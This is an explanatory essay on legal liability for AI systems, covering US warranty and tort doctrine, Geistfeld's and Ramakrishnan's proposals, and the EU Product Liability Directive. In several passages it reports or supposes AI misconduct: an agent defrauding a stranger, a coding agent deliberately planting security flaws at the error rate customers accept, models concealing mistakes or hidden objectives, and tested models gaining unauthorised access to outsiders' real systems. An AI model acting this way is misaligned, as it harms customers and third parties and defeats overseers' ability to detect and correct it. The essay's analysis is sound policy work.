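| A | The buyer's family, household and house guests | Personal injury | No claim | No claim |
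| B | Any individual the goods could reasonably be expected to affect | Personal injury | Can claim | No claim |
| C | Any person, including a company, the goods could reasonably be expected to affect | Any injury, though courts disagree about purely financial loss | Can claim | Might have a claim |

Version A is the most common. It would help a child burned by her parents' toaster, but not a tenant hurt by something the landlord bought, because the tenant isn't part of the landlord's household. Some states, including Massachusetts, have written their own broader rules.

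In a state that does protect the tenant, the seller can't exclude the tenant from a warranty it gives the landlord. But if the seller validly sold the controller "as is", neither the landlord nor the tenant can rely on an implied warranty. The drafters also left courts to decide whether a buyer can sue a company further up the supply chain, such as the developer of the model inside the controller.

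### Purely financial losses

The tenant could sue for negligence without any contract. The café's claim would probably fail even if the seller had been careless, because the economic loss rule, the principle behind *East River*, keeps most purely financial losses out of tort. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) includes two older cases showing that the rule also applies to losses suffered by strangers. In *Robins Dry Dock* (1927), a dry dock carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller, and a business that had contracted to use the boat could not recover its losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on a careless audit of a borrower, but the accountants owed it nothing because they had no special relationship with it.

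If the boiler had also flooded the café and ruined its ovens, the café could have claimed for the ovens and for the trade it lost while replacing them. The supplier that goes unpaid because an AI system misread its invoice has suffered no damage to its property, so it has no negligence claim against the system's seller. It can still demand payment from the wholesaler, which owes it the money.

The rule leaves a bigger gap when an AI agent cheats somebody. Ramakrishnan imagines a user telling an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent doing so by defrauding a stranger. The developer didn't intend the fraud, so it hasn't committed fraud, and under the usual rule it had no duty to take care to avoid causing a stranger financial loss.

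Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. One argument for this duty is that many developers have promised governments, partly for the public's benefit, to guard against such behaviour. Those promises were too vague to work as warranties, but here they would only help to show that the duty exists. The court would decide what care it required.

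New York's highest court moved in this direction in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). It allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank allegedly knew or should have known that he might. A developer that has seen its model deceive people in tests is in a similar position. The new duty would not help the café, though, because closing an air vent is not comparable to a crime.

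### Geistfeld's tort warranty

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that US law already has a kind of warranty for physical injuries that works without a contract. His argument starts with section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts adopted in the 1960s and 1970s. As *The Non-Product Defense* quotes it, the section makes the seller of a dangerously defective product liable for physical harm even if it "has exercised all possible care" and the victim has no contract with it. Courts had been moving towards this rule as mass production spread. Lawfare quotes Justice Traynor, who later wrote *Seely*, explaining that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets that the public can't inspect or understand, and AI users are in a similar position.

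Most lawyers assume that the drafters of section 402A were thinking of manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. Geistfeld believes they were describing a tort warranty, a guarantee imposed by injury law that a product will not malfunction in ways consumers don't expect. Because this warranty doesn't come from a contract, the seller can't disclaim it, and the victim can sue without having a contract with the seller (privity) or notifying the seller promptly.

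The institute's *Restatement (Third)*, from 1998, instead defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and treats malfunctions in the same way. Geistfeld thinks this works for an airbag, which its maker designs to inflate under specified conditions. An airbag that inflates correctly has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger still gets hurt. But developers often give an AI safety system a goal, such as "filter harmful content", so each harmful answer that gets through departs from what they intended.

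Suppose one developer's filter blocks 990 of every 1,000 dangerous answers, while a rival has no filter. On Geistfeld's reading of the *Restatement (Third)*, the first developer is strictly liable for harm from the ten it missed, however carefully it built the filter. The rival never intended to block anything, so its 1,000 dangerous answers are not malfunctions, and its victims must prove that the design was defective. Geistfeld calls the safer developer's extra liability a "perfection tax".

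Under the tort warranty, the court would instead decide whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers expected. If the developer has adequately warned consumers that some harmful answers get through, they don't expect perfection, so one failure doesn't prove a malfunction.

The perfection tax may be less of a danger than Geistfeld fears. A court could define the filter's intended design as one that blocks about 99% of dangerous answers, especially if the developer had published that figure. Ten failures in 1,000 would then be consistent with that design. But the developer can't be sure which definition a court will choose, and that uncertainty alone might discourage it from adding a filter.

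### What consumers expect from AI

Geistfeld's test depends on consumers having expectations that a court can identify. Nearly everybody expects that a boiler controller won't gas the tenants and that a chatbot won't encourage a child to kill himself. People agree much less about how often a chatbot's answers about medicines should be right, and their opinions may change with each new model.

In a Jotwell review of an earlier article, the law professor Gregory Keating discusses how Geistfeld handles this problem. Geistfeld separates malfunctions, where consumers have settled expectations, from disputes about design, where most consumers don't know how safe the product could be. In design disputes, the standard is what a well-informed consumer would expect. That consumer might accept the obvious dangers of a motorcycle, but would not accept a car without airbags if a safer one were available.

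Keating doubts that this gives courts enough guidance, because even well-informed people disagree about how much safety they want. A parent and a novelist could both fully understand how a chatbot's filter works and want very different settings. Keating also cites *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, which concerned an off-road vehicle that was surprisingly unstable on ordinary roads. Its shape was a reasonable compromise for off-road driving, but the vehicle still fell short of what drivers legitimately expected. Combining the two standards into one, as Geistfeld does, may hide that conflict.

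A warning such as "this assistant may give harmful advice" could also let a developer get around the tort warranty's bar on disclaimers, if it lowers what consumers expect. Geistfeld requires the warning to be adequate, so a vague sentence shouldn't be enough. The airbag example also suggests a limit. Whatever the warning said, an informed consumer would refuse a chatbot that encourages suicide in one conversation in 10,000 if a rival had nearly eliminated the problem. But that reasoning applies to disputes about design. The warning could matter much more if courts treat the same conversation as a malfunction, so courts should be reluctant to let a warning excuse a failure that the developer could readily have prevented.

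### A malfunction rule within negligence

Ramakrishnan would make claims easier to prove without making developers strictly liable. Proving carelessness may require experts who understand how companies train models. Many of these experts have worked for the leading developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, a claimant who showed that the model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

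The rule adapts an old principle of negligence law, that some accidents don't ordinarily happen unless somebody was careless. Ramakrishnan suggests two possible definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. The tenant could rely on the second definition. The seller could still defend itself with its test records, and a jury that believed the seller had taken reasonable care would have to reject the claim. Under Geistfeld's tort warranty, the seller would have to pay if the controller had malfunctioned, even if the seller had been careful.

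Under the tort warranty, testing helps a developer only if it prevents injuries, while under Ramakrishnan's rule it also gives the developer a defence. Negligence cases also reveal more about how companies behave, because claimants have a reason to investigate. In one lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

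Warnings would matter less under the definition based on unlawful conduct. An agent that steals from a stranger has malfunctioned even if its developer warned the buyer that it might. That definition is a firmer standard than consumer expectations for the worst kinds of misaligned behaviour.

### Is an AI app a product?

The tort warranty applies only to products, so a chatbot company usually argues first that it provides a service or publishes speech. McWaters and Stubblefield report that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

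A missing age check is clearly on the app's side of that line. A chatbot's message encouraging a child to harm himself is harder to place, because it is expression but also a result of how the company designed and trained the model. Plaintiffs' lawyers will therefore attribute the harm to design, for example by alleging that the company built the chatbot to keep users talking. The ruling came before any trial, and in July 2025 the judge refused to certify an immediate appeal, so other courts may follow the ruling but are not bound by it.

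In February 2026 a California court grouped several lawsuits under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". McWaters and Stubblefield, who work at a law firm that defends companies, see this as a sign that courts are becoming more receptive to the theory that product liability law covers AI systems, though a title is weak evidence of that. The AI LEAD Act would settle the question by statute if Congress passed it.

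### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. It applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected by one day in May. Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). Most routine updates probably won't, because a modification generally has to create or increase a risk in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee.

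If the landlord's building were in Lyon, the tenant could claim against the controller's maker and, if a defect in the model inside it had caused the leak, against the model's developer too. Neither company could use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the tenant. The tenant would have to prove a defect, but the court would presume one if the tenant showed that an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use had caused the injury, or if the tenant had a plausible case and a company failed to disclose relevant evidence. The companies could try to rebut the presumption in either case. This liability would put more pressure on the developer than most warranties do, because its usual disclaimers to the controller's maker would be no defence against the tenant.

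The café would get nothing, because the Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property or lost data, plus the financial losses that follow from these. It excludes property that people use only for work and data they use for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deletes their family photographs could therefore claim the cost of restoring them, but PocketOS couldn't claim for its customers' bookings.

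ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with JPMorgan's approach to its own AI agent, which leaves clients to bear the losses the agent causes. The Directive won't change that, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. For those, European businesses still depend mainly on contracts.

Manufacturers also have a defence if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. A developer could argue that no existing test would have revealed a model's hidden objective. That argument would fail if the developer had warranted that the model had no such objective.

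The new rights may arrive late in some countries. EU members must put the Directive into national law, and on 4 December Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, never became law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the proposal's withdrawal, and notes that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate. Lawmakers are divided over bringing AI liability rules back (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

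### Failures that nobody notices

The tenant knows that something went wrong, but a business whose AI agent secretly works against it may never find out and so never make a claim.

Suppose the wholesaler uses an agent to buy $5 million of stock a year, and the agent slightly favours certain suppliers because of a quirk in its training. This adds 1% to the wholesaler's costs, or $50,000 a year. The right goods arrive on time and no single price looks strange, because the gap between what the agent pays and an outside quote already varies from order to order, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1%, the wholesaler would need to check this many orders:

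((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 ÷ 1)² ≈ 784

At $100 a check, that would cost about $78,000, more than a year's losses. The wholesaler would be sensible to skip the checks, even if the seller had promised that the agent would always seek the best price.

Deliberate sabotage could be equally hard to detect. If a coding agent can write secure software but deliberately leaves a security flaw in one program in 500, the customer will probably attribute the flaw to ordinary error. Customers would notice a high rate of flaws, so sabotage is most dangerous when it stays close to the error rate they already accept.

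Warranties can make this worse by rewarding the appearance of reliability. Suppose a system makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 hidden ones a year, and each costs the customer $2,000. Customers notice and claim for 90% of the obvious mistakes but only 5% of the hidden ones. The obvious mistakes cost the seller $180,000 and the hidden ones $10,000, although they do equal harm. If fixing either type costs $50,000, the seller will fix only the obvious ones.

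The seller could also save money by making failures harder to see. If the system stopped displaying an error message and filled in a plausible figure instead, 50 obvious mistakes might become hidden. The seller's expected bill would fall by:

50 × (90% − 5%) × $2,000 = $85,000

If an AI system made as many mistakes as before but customers stopped noticing them, customers would be no better off, and probably worse off, because they could no longer correct the mistakes. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because if engineers train the next version to produce fewer complaints, a mistake that the customer doesn't notice scores as well as a correct answer.

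A buyer could ask for a warranty that the model has no hidden objectives, but the buyer couldn't easily check whether that was true. Even a developer can't be certain about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade its models' behaviour. It also lists reasons the company could be wrong, including that its models may be better at acting covertly, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

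Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an outside evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they depended on the company's own account of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A customer deciding whether to believe a warranty would normally see even less than the reviewers did.

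Developers can miss harmful actions even when they have records of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

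The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in tests that deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, a model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). None of these outsiders had bought the model, so a warranty to customers would not have covered them, however quickly the actions were discovered.

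Liability can also discourage a developer from keeping the records that would reveal a failure. Ramakrishnan points out that if criminals use a model through the developer's API, the developer's logs may show which model they used. If they download the model and run it themselves, their victims will find that much harder to prove. A developer worried only about lawsuits could therefore prefer to offer its model for download, even though that is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may hold the riskier choice against the developer. Contract warranties impose strict liability, which doesn't offset it.

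The UCC's four-year limit may run out before a hidden failure comes to light. The EU Directive gives victims three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, normally within an overall limit of ten years.

### Losses larger than the company

A company can't lose more than everything it has, so its financial reason to prevent a disaster stops growing once the disaster is large enough to bankrupt it. A developer worth $5 billion would lose the same amount by causing $200 billion of harm as by causing $5 billion.

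Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer of this size that faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows what each programme would cost if the developer were strictly liable.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
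| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is the best for society as a whole. It costs $400 million including expected harm, compared with just over $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer can lose only $5 billion of the $200 billion, so it would choose the basic programme.

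Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better here, because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. On these figures, negligence would improve the developer's incentive, but not enough to make it choose the comprehensive programme. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and escape liability, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million in costs and expected liability. The comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and could save the developer at most $50 million in expected liability, so the developer would still reject it.

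A developer that already expects to go bankrupt may even become less careful. If it is awaiting trial for a disaster it caused, a risky new model could earn enough to save it, and it has little left to lose if the model causes another. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or independent experts need to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

Contract warranties usually give developers no added incentive to prevent very large losses, because liability caps apply at much smaller amounts. If a developer owes each customer at most a year's fees, the contract gives it no more reason to prevent a $200 billion disaster than to prevent a loss equal to those fees. Most victims of such a disaster would also be outsiders to the contract.

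Insurance lets a company pay for larger losses, but not for anything close to $200 billion. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon estimates that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one model's failure. A government could agree to cover such losses. That would help victims, but it would give developers no extra reason to be careful unless the government charged riskier developers more.

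Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and they think specialist cover will grow as cyber insurance did, which is now a $16.6 billion-a-year business in the United States. Their view seems plausible for misread invoices and faulty boilers, where losses are mostly separate and insurers can learn from experience, but it is less reassuring about the simultaneous claims that worry Kalinich.

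Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises another objection to strict liability for ordinary injuries. He argues that making AI companies pay for every injury would duplicate insurance that many victims already have. Suppose strict liability made an AI fitness coach safer and saved the average user $10 a year in injuries, but the company's liability insurance added $30 a year to the subscription. The average user would be worse off unless they valued the chance of extra compensation at $20 a year or more. They would also still be paying for health insurance that covers the same hospital treatment.

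The duplication would be smaller where health insurers can recover their costs from the company responsible. The objection is also weak in the wholesaler's case, since the wholesaler probably has no other insurance against misread invoices. However, the objection is consistent with Geistfeld's case for a tort warranty, which would make companies pay for unexpected malfunctions but not for every injury their AI causes.

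Under the EU Directive, member states may set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. If the AI industry funded such a scheme through a flat levy, careful developers would help pay for disasters caused by careless ones. A levy that rose with each developer's risk would give developers a reason to reduce their risk, but it would require a way to measure that risk first.
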